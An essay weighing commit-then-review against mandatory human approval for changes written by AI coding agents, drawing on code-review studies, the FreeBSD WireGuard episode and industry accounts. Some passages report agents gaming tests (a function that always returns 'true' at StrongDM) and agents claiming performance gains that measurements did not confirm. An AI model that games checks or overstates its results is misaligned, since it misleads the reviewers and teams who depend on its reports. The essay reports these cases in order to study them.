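# Commit-then-review and autonomous coding agents: whether its preconditions hold

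## How commit-then-review works and what it relied on

Commit-then-review is a rule for changing a software project's shared code. Developers the project trusts add their changes immediately, and other developers review the changes afterwards and can have them removed. Under the more common rule, approval before merge, someone other than the author must accept a change before it is added. The Apache web server project adopted commit-then-review in the late 1990s, when a fairly small group made most of the changes and knew one another's work. Coding agents are AI systems that take a task, edit a codebase, run tests and submit a change with little human help. They can produce changes faster than people can approve them, which has made commit-then-review attractive again. Whether the rule should apply to agents' changes depends on what made it safe for changes made by people.

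A software project keeps one main version of its program's text, often spread over thousands of files, and a record of every earlier state. A developer works on a private copy and produces a change, which is a list of lines to add and remove. Merging a change means applying it to the main version. Programmers in the 1990s called this "commit", which gave commit-then-review its name. Most people who write changes cannot merge them. They open a pull request, which shows the proposed change beside the current code so that others can discuss it and then merge or close it. A committer is someone the project has given the right to merge changes. If a merged change turns out badly, a committer can revert it by merging a new change that undoes it.

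### One change under each rule

Suppose a developer writes a twenty-line fix for a web server that mishandles a certain kind of request. Under approval before merge, the developer posts the fix, in older projects by email and now usually as a pull request. One or more people read it and comment, the developer revises it, and it enters the main version only after somebody accepts it. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, read the written rules of 25 projects and found that the strictness of this policy varied. MySQL and Mozilla required two reviewers for every change, however senior its author. Linux required the consent of whoever maintained that part of the system. Apache and Subversion also had a lazy variant, in which a core developer posts a change, sets a period for objections and takes silence as approval.

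Under commit-then-review, a committer merges the same fix straight away. The version control system then emails the change and its author's explanation to a list that the core developers are supposed to follow, and whoever knows that part of the server reads it. If nobody replies, the fix stays. If someone spots a fault, the author usually merges a correction. Any one core developer who finds the change unacceptable can have it removed from the shared code by vetoing it. The project assumes agreement until somebody objects, which Apache calls lazy consensus.

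The same people could review a change with the same care whether they do it before or after the merge. If nobody gets round to reviewing it, a change that needs approval before merge waits in a queue and has no effect, but under commit-then-review it is already part of the program.

Nine of the projects that Rigby and colleagues list allowed commit-then-review, but only for certain people and certain changes. All nine also kept some form of approval before merge.

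### Why the Apache server project merged first

Apache began with a much stricter procedure, which Roy Fielding, one of the server's developers, summarised in a slide called *Development Process Evolution*. Developers voted on each proposed change with +1 for yes, 0 for indifference and -1 for a veto, and a change needed three +1 votes and no veto. A shared version control system later let developers merge changes themselves, and commit-then-review followed.

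Fielding's slide *Commit-then-Review 1998* says the switch followed complaints that the main developers' time was fragmented, reviews did not coincide with the hours when people worked, and contributions were uneven. The slides are notes for a talk and give no figures. For example, a volunteer might write a change on a free evening, only for the third vote to arrive on a day when they were busy. The remedy was to merge first and review from the logs, under lazy consensus "when consensus is likely". That condition limits the rule to changes the author expects nobody to oppose, and the author judges which changes those are.

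Another Apache project, the application server Geronimo, took the opposite approach in 2006 and required three other committers to review, apply and test each change before voting for it. Hiram Chirino, a developer who wanted to move some modules into Geronimo from a sister project, complained on a blog that everyone had agreed to the move beforehand, yet the votes were still not in after 12 days for a job that used to take ten seconds. Chirino also objected that Geronimo's developers had specialised, so people who knew nothing about the transaction manager would end up voting on changes to it and "pretending they understand", but acknowledged that developers might eventually learn the rest of the system this way.

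Twelve days was a bad case, though perhaps a typical bad case. In the archives that Rigby and colleagues studied, a change posted for approval usually got its first reply within hours, and the median discussion was over in one or two days. But those figures exclude changes that nobody answered, which made up about a quarter of those posted at Apache and two thirds at FreeBSD, an operating system project. Only 2% to 5% of reviews began more than a week after posting, so a change that wasn't reviewed early tended not to be reviewed at all.

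### The conditions that kept mistakes small

Some faulty changes get in under any rule. A rough formula helps to show what stopped them from doing lasting damage when the reading came second:

harm ≈ N × p × (h × T + c)

Here N is the number of changes merged in some period and p is the share of them that are faulty. T is the time a faulty change stays in before someone finds and removes it, h is the damage it does per hour until then, and c is the effort needed to remove it. Requiring approval before merge is meant to lower p by catching faults. Commit-then-review gives up that check, so it has to keep the other terms low and do what it can about p by choosing who may merge. It relied on five conditions to do this.

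Earned trust lowers p, and projects gave people the right to merge after seeing their work, usually a good deal of it. In the projects that Rigby and colleagues measured, contributors whose changes were reviewed after merge had typically been around for 1.5 to 3.5 years, about twice as long as those whose changes went through approval. Trust predicts future behavior from a person's record, and a patient impostor can build a good record to gain that trust, as happened before a backdoor was planted in the xz compression library.

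Personal accountability affects both p and T. Someone whose name is on a change, and who will have to explain it to colleagues, has a reason to check it before merging. The same person can also repair it fastest afterwards, because nobody else knows as well what the change was meant to do. Accountability in this sense depends mostly on the person being available after the merge.

Small changes shorten T and reduce c. A reader can hold twenty lines in mind and see what is wrong with them, and reverting twenty lines rarely affects anything else. Rigby and colleagues found a general policy that changes should be small, independent and complete, so that a bug fix was not mixed with a re-indentation of the whole file. They credit Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb with first noticing that open-source changes were smaller than commercial ones, in an earlier study of the Apache server, *A Case Study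 of Open Source Software Development* (2000).

People can read every commit when the volume is low. Apache's archive holds about 32,000 commits over 9.8 years, or roughly nine a day, so a core developer could look through all of them. FreeBSD merged closer to 90 a day, and its readers had to divide the system among themselves.

Easy rollback keeps c low, but how much a revert can undo depends heavily on where the merged code goes next. If the main version is a development copy that reaches users only at the next release, h stays small for months and a revert restores nearly everything. If a merge goes live within minutes, a revert still restores the code, but it can't recover deleted records or make leaked passwords secret again.

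All five depend on somebody reading the change. If nobody does, T lasts until the fault shows up in use, and trust, small size and an easy revert only give reason to hope that the fault will be mild. The reader must also be competent, because T is shortened by a higher detection rate, the probability that a person who reads a faulty change notices the fault. Commit-then-review doesn't assign anyone in particular to read a change. Rigby and Storey (2011), in *Understanding Broadcast Based Peer Review in Open Source Software Projects*, describe how changes go out to thousands of potentially interested people, and treat it as surprising that this works so well.

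### What the review archives show

Rigby and colleagues recovered the reviews of six large projects from their mailing lists and compared the two rules. Each range below runs from the lowest project median to the highest and covers only changes that received at least one reply.

| | Approval before merge | Commit-then-review |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added and removed | 11–32 | 12–35 |
| Hours to first reply | 2.3–6.5 | 1.9–4.0 |
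| Hours to last reply | 23–46 | 5.6–19.4 |
| Reviewers who replied | 2 in all projects but Gnome | 1 |
| Issues raised | 1–2 | 1 |
| Author's days with the project | 275–564 | 558–1,269 |
| Most experienced reviewer's days with the project | 708–1,110 | 715–1,573 |

The changes were tiny, and the same size under both rules. Each month, Apache's reviewers took part in about 40 reviews before merge and 18 after. For commit-then-review, the time to first reply matters most because it measures how long a fault sat in the shared code before anyone pointed it out. Three quarters of first replies came within about 13 hours, and only 2% to 3% of issues surfaced after more than a week. That is impressive, but the figures exclude faults that nobody reported on the list.

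It is harder to tell whether reviews after merge caught fewer defects. Open-source developers did not record defects, so Rigby and colleagues counted issues, meaning each place where a reviewer interrupted the quoted code to comment. Some of these were questions or misunderstandings by the reviewer. In a statistical model that held change size, number of reviewers and people's experience constant, reviews after merge at Apache closed 37% sooner than reviews before merge and raised about a quarter fewer issues. The gap in issues was 22 to 54 percentage points across the four projects that used both rules. Reviewers may look less carefully at code that is already merged. Committers may also have merged first only when they expected no argument, as Fielding had advised in his slide, so those changes had fewer problems. The archives lack the evidence to separate these explanations. The number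 of reviewers had the largest effect in the model. Doubling it was associated with 46% more issues and reviews more than twice as long. Commit-then-review normally involves a single reviewer, which accounts for some of its speed.

Only 8% of Apache's commits drew a reply. Rigby and colleagues treat a reply as a sign of a possible problem, because reviewers customarily wrote only when they had something to add. On that view, most of the other 92% were reviewed and accepted without comment. That may well be right, but it can't be confirmed from the archive, because neither an unread commit nor a silently approved one leaves any record of review.

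The better evidence is that the number of reviews rose and fell with the number of commits. The monthly correlation was 0.80 in the Apache archive, and the correlation at FreeBSD was 0.82. One Apache developer had feared that the rule would decay into "commit-then-whatever", but Rigby and colleagues conclude that reviewers probably kept up. The correlation shows that the share of commits drawing a reply did not collapse in busy months. It would be much the same whether reviewers had always read every commit or always read a third of them.

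According to a footnote, the correlation for Subversion leaves out one month with 1,400 commits and only 26 reviews. An average Subversion month had around 420 commits and 33 reviews, so commits that month were more than triple the average while reviews were slightly below average. The surge may have had a harmless cause, but it is the only evidence in the data of what happens when volume jumps well past its usual level.

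Reviewing also depended on few people. Apache had about 16 active reviewers of merged changes in a typical month, and the most active of them were involved in 72% of those reviews. Rigby and colleagues attribute the low number of reviews per person to "inherent human limits" and specialisation. In interviews, developers said they would rather ignore a change than rush its review. That habit is sensible when ignored changes stay out of the codebase, but it is less reassuring under commit-then-review, because the change has already been merged.

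### A written version of the bargain

LLVM, a project that builds compilers (programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run), still allows review after merge. Its code-review policy requires review first for significant changes, but developers may merge smaller changes, or changes to components they own, before review if the community is likely to agree with them. If there is any uncertainty, review comes first. The policy adds size and ownership to Fielding's condition, "when consensus is likely".

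The rest of the policy mostly covers the author's duties after the merge. Authors must respond promptly to comments made after the merge, and failure to do so is grounds for a revert. Anyone who raises a concern that would have warranted discussion before the merge may ask for a revert, and the author must carry it out promptly, even while disagreeing. A late objection does not have to meet a higher standard than an early one. The policy adds that a request to revert implies no fault and that the change may well be merged again unchanged. This makes a revert less embarrassing for the author, so people are less hesitant to ask for one.

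LLVM, however, does not accept silence as approval. Once an author sends a change out for review, someone must explicitly accept it. Apache's lazy variant set a deadline for objections, which LLVM's policy forbids. The two forms of review are still closely related. In a mailing-list exchange preserved by Hähnle (2019), in *[RFC] High-Level Code-Review Documentation Update*, the LLVM developer David Blaikie argued that reviewers who approve a change are saying they would be comfortable merging it themselves, subject to review afterwards. On this view, approval puts a second person's reputation behind the change, and review can continue after the merge.

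### WireGuard in FreeBSD

WireGuard is a program that encrypts connections between computers. In 2020 Netgate, a firewall company whose products run on FreeBSD, paid for a version that would run inside FreeBSD's kernel. Matt Macy, a FreeBSD committer, wrote it. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a fault there can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it.

This case departed from pure commit-then-review because Macy opened the change for public comment in August, under the title *Wireguard merge* (2020), before merging it. Volunteers tested it for three months and kept crashing it. In late November a tester reported another kernel crash, and the fix proposed in the thread was a one-second pause in the shutdown code. One commenter was content to let the change go into the development version, with "any remaining debug to occur there". Macy merged it on 29 November.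 The commit record (Macy, 2020, *svn commit*) lists one reviewer and more than fifty new files.

The code stayed for three and a half months. In March 2021, about two weeks before the release of FreeBSD 13.0, WireGuard's creator Jason Donenfeld, the FreeBSD developer Kyle Evans and the programmer Matt Dunwoodie went through it and spent a week rewriting it. Donenfeld (2021), in *[ANNOUNCE] WireGuard for FreeBSD in development for 13.y*, described pauses inserted to hide timing errors, checks that always passed, buffer overflows, missing parts of the protocol and "catastrophic cryptographic vulnerabilities". The change had also added 40,000 lines of poorly integrated cryptographic code, which Donenfeld replaced with an 1,800-line file.

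Evans (2021), one of the three people who had just rewritten the driver, replied on the same list and thought Donenfeld's account was overstated. Evans confirmed the pauses and crashes, but could recall only one security bypass and one check that always passed, where Donenfeld had used the plural for both. There was one buffer overflow, which a skilled attacker already on the machine could have used to run code with full privileges. Evans declined to judge the cryptography or the missing parts of the protocol, saying "I'm not qualified".

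Of the five conditions, small size failed most plainly. Nobody reads tens of thousands of lines of cryptography the way Apache's developers read twenty lines of web server code. Accountability failed too because, by Donenfeld's account, the author had moved on after the merge and people who had not written the code had to repair it. The trust condition was met in that Macy had earned the right to merge, but a good record elsewhere in the system did not guarantee the quality of this code. In its response, *statement on FreeBSD development processes* (Johnston, 2021), the FreeBSD Core team acknowledged that the project relies on developers' own judgement in seeking review, and conceded "a real gap".

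The code lacked competent review both before and after the merge. Edge (2021) reports in *WireGuard bounces off FreeBSD* that Netgate's director of software engineering pointed out, correctly, that the code had been open to public review since August. Macy had said in a bug report that it was unclear who in FreeBSD had both the background in cryptography and the energy to review the protocol. Donenfeld had the background, but the two could not work together. Donenfeld complained that reviews were ignored, and Macy complained of a reviewer who would engage only with Macy sitting there. Other developers fixed bugs and wrote tests during the winter, but the serious faults survived. The one named approval had not kept them out either. The case is therefore stronger evidence against cursory review, whether before or after merging, than against merging first.

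Rollback still worked, because the code was in the development version and the branches prepared for the release, but 13.0 was not yet out. In *Removing WireGuard Support From FreeBSD Base*, Evans (2021) announced that all of the code would be removed, including the week-old rewrite, because three developers checking one another's work was too low a bar for a driver with such security implications. The revert delayed WireGuard until October 2022, when it returned in a merge with four named reviewers, recorded by Baldwin (2022) in *Import the WireGuard driver from zx2c4.com*.

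## The case for a person's approval before every merge

People who want a person to approve every agent change see the agent as a first-time contributor. It may well write better code than most first-time contributors, but it lacks the record of work that earns a committer the right to merge, so they think someone should read each change before it is merged.

Agents also give reviewers less reason to trust a change because of who submitted it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, at a large multinational software company, then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. One interviewee used to read reliable colleagues' work less closely. Now that reviewers often can't tell how much of a change a colleague wrote, or even read, every pull request needs "the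 exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from the Debian operating system project and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, already require human review of every pull request.

People who want a person to approve every merge don't necessarily object to agent-written code. Rahman, Alam and Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a change. When a newcomer submitted AI-written code, respondents cared more about whether the newcomer visibly took part in the review than about their profile reputation. They wanted a contributor who could explain the change.

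GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, makes the best-known version of the argument in *Code review in the age of AI*. GitHub argues that the developer who presses the merge button is responsible for the code, whoever or whatever wrote it, and that nothing ships until "a person is willing to own it". GitHub also sells the Copilot coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in placing responsibility with the customer, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

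GitHub's version requires approval from only one person, so a developer can give an agent a task, skim the result and merge it without anyone else looking at it. Supporters of a stricter rule want a colleague to approve the change as well, because any misunderstanding in the developer's instructions is likely to affect the developer's review too.

### What the approver is there to catch

GitHub wrote in 2025 that AI models should handle the mechanical part of review, such as typos, unused arguments, missing checks and familiar security holes. People should decide whether to split a service in two, whether to fix old shortcuts now or later, and whether to build the feature at all. Models have since become much better at reasoning about design. Whether to build a feature is harder to leave to them, because the answer depends on what the project's owners want, and even a very capable model has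 to learn that from the owners.

An interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues said that agents tend to add code for situations that may never arise. The reviewer can't tell whether the author wanted this code, and on asking, often learns that the author didn't. Such code can pass every test, yet the project may have to maintain it for years. Among survey respondents, 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

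How much approval helps depends on how often reviewers notice faults. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes and 50 are faulty, including changes that work but that nobody wanted. If reviewers notice each fault with probability d, they let through 50 × (1 − d) faulty changes on average. Careful reviewers who notice 60% of the faults let 20 through, while tired reviewers who notice 10% let 45 through and still delay every change. The case for universal approval therefore needs evidence that people read agents' changes and notice what is wrong.

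### Amazon after its outages

Amazon became the standard example of a company that reintroduced human review after AI-related failures, but the details are disputed. In early March 2026, its retail site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

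Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Both accounts could be true, since a company can slow down risky changes without requiring senior approval.

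Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a firmer case. After an earlier interruption that press reports linked to Kiro, its AI coding tool, Amazon said it had added mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems customers are using. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said any developer tool could cause the same problem. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates that statement to about 20 February and the one about the retail site to 11 March.

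Amazon confirms that a second person checks access to live systems but denies having a sign-off rule for AI-assisted code. Neither statement shows that approval before merge would have prevented an outage. Amazon says the mistake in the retail incident was in advice that an engineer followed, and someone reviewing a code change might never have seen that advice.

### What public repositories record

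Public repositories show how agents' changes are handled where no single company sets the rules. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened on GitHub. The sample came from the AIDev dataset and was limited to projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks). No review by a human or machine was recorded for 61.4% of the pull requests, and another 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers. The remaining 15.9% had some recorded human involvement.

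Much of this reflects the projects rather than the agents. Duma and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests within projects that had both. Records show people taking part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. Agents' changes in those projects received some kind of review slightly more often. By subtraction, about 74% of agent pull requests in the remaining projects had no recorded review. Many of those projects may review very little code, whoever writes it.

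People participated differently in the two kinds of review. Among reviewed pull requests, people handled 25.2% of the human-written ones without an AI reviewer, compared with 8.1% of the agents'. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written changes. A person who gives such an instruction has taken part in the review but may not have evaluated the code.

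A change with no review record may still have been read, because a maintainer can merge it without comment. The Apache commits that drew no reply may have been read too. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if somebody silently approved it. Their figures also count pull requests, not merges, so they don't show how much unreviewed code entered these projects. Without a record, though, nobody can later check whether a person evaluated the change. Existing records can also overstate review, because the category for human review includes comments as thin as "thanks".

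Even a recorded approval can leave the main claim unchecked. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that the agent Devin made to the scheduling program Cal.com. Devin reported cutting a function's running time from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes after the pull request opened, one maintainer suggested a stricter time limit in the accompanying test. A second maintainer approved the change, and it was merged after 1.1 hours. The test capped the running time, so the maintainers weren't relying on the description alone, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

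Qi and colleagues then ran 30 merged performance fixes by agents, each of which also changed a test. Eighteen achieved the speed-up the agent had claimed, three achieved a smaller one, and nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Speed-ups are unusually hard to judge by reading code, so these figures probably overstate how often approval fails on ordinary changes. Some of the 30 may also have had no independent reviewer. Even so, a project that treats a merge as proof that someone checked the agent's claim would often be wrong.

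Reviewers seem to miss design problems too. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents often ignored code they could have reused and so produced more duplication than human developers. Reviewers nevertheless wrote about the agents' contributions in more neutral or positive terms. Tone is an indirect measure of scrutiny, but duplication is a design fault that supporters of human approval expect an approver to notice.

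### Whether people notice planted faults

The cleanest test would be to give professional developers AI-written code with known faults and count how many they find. Several recent experiments come close, but none yields that number.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, and the researchers had planted faults in it. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and rotated the labels, so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without. Participants looked longer at labelled passages, by up to 60% when the code was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The extra time may have helped, since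 an earlier eye-tracking study found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but Khojah and colleagues deliberately did not score whether participants found the faults.

In a much larger experiment, telling reviewers whether an author had used AI had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or its author. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked each of 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which had two to four planted bugs each. A message with each piece stated whether its author had used AI, and a title presented the author as either a beginner or a principal engineer. The engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when the author was presented as a principal engineer.

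Butler and colleagues measured ratings and the number of comments, not bugs found. They did notice that some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study they began requiring at least one. This is discouraging, though people may put less effort into an experiment than into code they will have to work with. If reviewers go easier on code that appears to come from a senior engineer, they may also go easier on an agent's change submitted under that engineer's name than on a stranger's change.

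*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) examines how people handle faults in code that an AI model had actually written, but the participants were 917 students on a beginners' programming course. When a student asked the model for a program and the result worked, the system inserted a small bug before showing it to them. Students usually responded by editing the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than after failures caused by a poor prompt. However, the course had warned them to expect mistakes, and automatic tests showed them that the program had failed. The experiment therefore measures how well people repair a fault they know about, whereas a reviewer has to notice it first.

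Starting from a machine review might help people detect more problems. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested this with 29 developers, who carried out 72 reviews of code with planted problems. The code was not presented as AI-written. Some participants started from a review by ChatGPT and kept 89% of the issues it raised. They reported more minor problems than participants who reviewed without it. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), they found no more serious problems, saved no time and felt no more confident. Current models review code far better than the ChatGPT of 2024, so the size of the benefit has probably changed, but people may still concentrate on the issues the machine points out.

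The rate at which people detect defects when reading agents' code remains unknown, which weakens any confident claim that approval is useful or useless.

### Approval under load

The main objection to requiring a person's approval for every merge is that people can't keep it up. When changes arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the easiest way to clear the queue is to approve without reading. One developer told Newman and colleagues that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said lots of people approve as a formality.

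The survey covered how often reviewers encountered particular problems and whether each had become more or less common since developers began writing code with AI.

| Problem | Met in at least about half of cases | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
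| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Respondents said that descriptions had improved, and they were evenly split on testing. But 56% found it harder than before to keep up with the volume of reviews, while 22% found it easier. A growing number of authors also can't explain their own changes, which is a particular problem for universal approval. If the author hasn't understood a change, only the approver is left to understand it, so approval no longer provides a second look.

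AI review has not removed the strain on reviewers. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and large majorities of those asked thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet none of four measures of its use or presence was associated with less difficulty in keeping up, and people who had used it reported slightly more. This is probably because overloaded reviewers are the first to turn to AI, and a survey taken at one time can't show how they would have coped without it.

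Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of approval becoming a formality. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the AIDev collection, over about seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and requests for changes fell by half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The pull requests hadn't become smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

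Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since a reviewer who had merely learned to trust an agent would still inspect its code as closely. This argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on comments to measure attention, and reviewers paying the same attention would report fewer faults if the code improved. All the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. Reviewers were also still withholding approval in most reviews at the end, so many of them had not started approving code automatically.

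Supporters of universal approval reply that teams should respond to overload by changing the conditions of review rather than abandoning it. Teams can give reviewers more time and send them fewer, better-prepared changes. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues largely agree. When choosing the two most helpful measures they had used or seen, 27% included a required self-review before submission, 26% giving the reviewer more context on the author's intent, 19% better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code, and 16% encouragement or incentives from management.

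Only 18% had seen a limit on the size or complexity of changes, but roughly six in ten of those ranked it in their top two. Assigning more people or hours was more common, at 31%, but only about a third of those who had seen it ranked it that highly. In answers to a separate question about reviewers' own habits, however, setting aside more time tied for first place with choosing what to read closely. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the measures led reviewers to catch more faults. Smaller and better-prepared changes also take authors longer to produce, so a company that follows this advice gives up some of the speed it adopted agents to gain.

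## The case for merging first and correcting afterwards

Supporters of merging first think this loss of speed costs more than the faults it prevents. The harm formula leaves out the cost of waiting. Let w be the value lost for each hour a finished change sits in a queue, D the hours it waits, and d the detection rate. If somebody will read the change under either rule, merging first is cheaper when

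w × D > p × d × (h × T + c)

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, reviewers notice 60% of the faults, and each merged fault does harm equivalent to 20 hours of work. Requiring approval before merging then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 hours per change, so it is worthwhile only if the wait causes less than 36 minutes of lost work. Agents increase the work lost to waiting, because they could already be building on the change. They also reduce the harm from each merged fault, because they can write the fix.

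Rare disasters can reverse the result. If one change in 10,000 would also cause a leak that takes 20,000 hours to deal with, approval saves another 1.2 hours per change, twice what it saves on all the ordinary faults combined.

### OpenAI's agent-written repository

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that worked this way. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write all of the product's code, tests and documentation. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines from roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. The team directing the work grew from three engineers to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in the result.

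The team merged about ten changes a day, close to Apache's nine, but its changes averaged more than 600 lines. The blog Entropic Thoughts cites a finding that reviewers catch about one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of review each day, provided they read fewer than about 50 lines in those ten minutes. If three engineers had reviewed at that pace for an hour every working day, they would have read about a tenth of the repository.

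An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the code, reviews it, asks other agents for reviews and revises it until all of them approve. People may review the pull request but don't have to, and Codex often merges it. Pull requests are short-lived and few checks can block them. If a test fails intermittently, the team often deals with it in a later run instead of delaying the merge. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a project with a low volume of changes.

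The team still enforces many rules automatically. Custom checks control which parts of the program may depend on which others, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix a violation.

### Clean-up as review after commit

Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, so a flaw in one merged change tends to spread to later ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up, until there was too much for them to handle. They then wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared code instead of duplicating a function. Codex now scans the repository on a schedule for code that breaks these principles, updates a quality grade for each area and opens small pull requests with repairs. Most take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. Another recurring task looks for documentation that no longer matches the code.

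These scans are an automated form of review after commit. Codex compares code already in the main version with the project's standards and proposes corrections. The scans run on a schedule, so unlike Apache's volunteer reviews, they don't depend on anyone's interest. Lopopolo reports that the team now catches bad patterns daily instead of letting them spread for days or weeks, which shortens T.

Codex scans the code as it stands, whereas Apache's reviewers checked each change. The scans are closer to what the programmer Martin Fowler calls refinement. Fowler (2021) argues in *Refinement Code Review* that developers review old code whenever they return to it and improve it, which concentrates attention on the code people read most. He makes an exception for security, because code can work for years before an attacker finds the hole. The scans have a similar weakness, because they look for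 violations of written principles and can miss a fault that no principle describes.

Lopopolo gives no rates of faults, reverts or incidents, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how much damage the team failed to prevent. He says the team doesn't yet know how the design will hold up over years, and warns that other repositories shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment in tooling. Most teams also start with existing code. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, compares these teams to self-driving cars sharing the road with human drivers, which is harder than having the road to themselves.

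### Reading later and not reading at all

People who favor fewer approvals often confuse the claim that review can happen after the merge with the claim that nobody needs to read the code at all. Only the first is commit-then-review, which still depends on somebody reading the change. A team that accepts the second claim could require every change to pass a long series of machine checks before it is merged.

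StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, follows the second claim. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives its rule as "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team soon found agents cheating on narrow tests, for example by writing a function that always returned "true". In response, it wrote scenarios describing what a user wants to accomplish from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A model estimates what share of the program's runs would satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside team of testers, but notes that security software is the last thing one would expect people to build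 from unreviewed code.

A scenario can only test behavior that someone thought to describe. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) gives an example from a program that decodes position reports. The correct fix was a single check that enough data remained before the program read a status field. The model added six checks, one of which could make the program skip the time field and then read part of it as the status. The tests still passed because none covered a message cut short at that point. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, but passing tests still can't rule them out.

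Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, replies that human review never guaranteed bug-free software either, and that extra passes by a machine are now cheap. Martin, a developer, no longer reads the code but writes the requirements, has several different models review each change and tries out the finished program. Martin admits that it "isn't safe to stop reading code" but accepts that risk in exchange for speed. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, also tells developers to stop reading code, except in truly critical systems.

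The programmer Kent Beck describes a different objection to later review: "If we don't review code before it's integrated we'll never review it." His answer in *idea codefeed* is "Maybe. Maybe not, though." He imagines a personal news feed that would alert developers when someone edits a file they recently changed or when two parts of the program become nearly identical. The feed would make later reading more likely, but it wouldn't give anyone the duty or the time to do it. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the Claude Code team at Anthropic looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts or incidents.

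### Monperrus's argument against human review

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in detail that people can stop reading most code changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) bases this argument on earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

Monperrus starts from the premise that agents can achieve all the goals of review at lower cost. He lists these goals as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. An agent can consider whole files, the tests and the code's history together, and can write an explanation of each merge. Monperrus notes that agents solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub. This evidence is indirect, because fixing a reported problem differs from noticing an unreported one. The c-CRAB benchmark tests review more directly. *The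 End of Code Review?* (2026), a summary of three papers from June, reports that review agents together handled only about 40% of the benchmark's real review tasks. Newer models may already do much better.

The premise is weakest on team awareness. Monperrus argues for each of the other goals but gives no separate argument for this one. He later accepts that teams may lose informal conversations and need pair programming or mentoring to replace them.

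Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end, partly for the familiar reason that reviewers can't keep up. He adds that people can't find subtle errors in plausible code by reading it, so their approval gives no real assurance. This second claim goes further than the evidence, because nobody knows how often reviewers catch errors in agents' changes.

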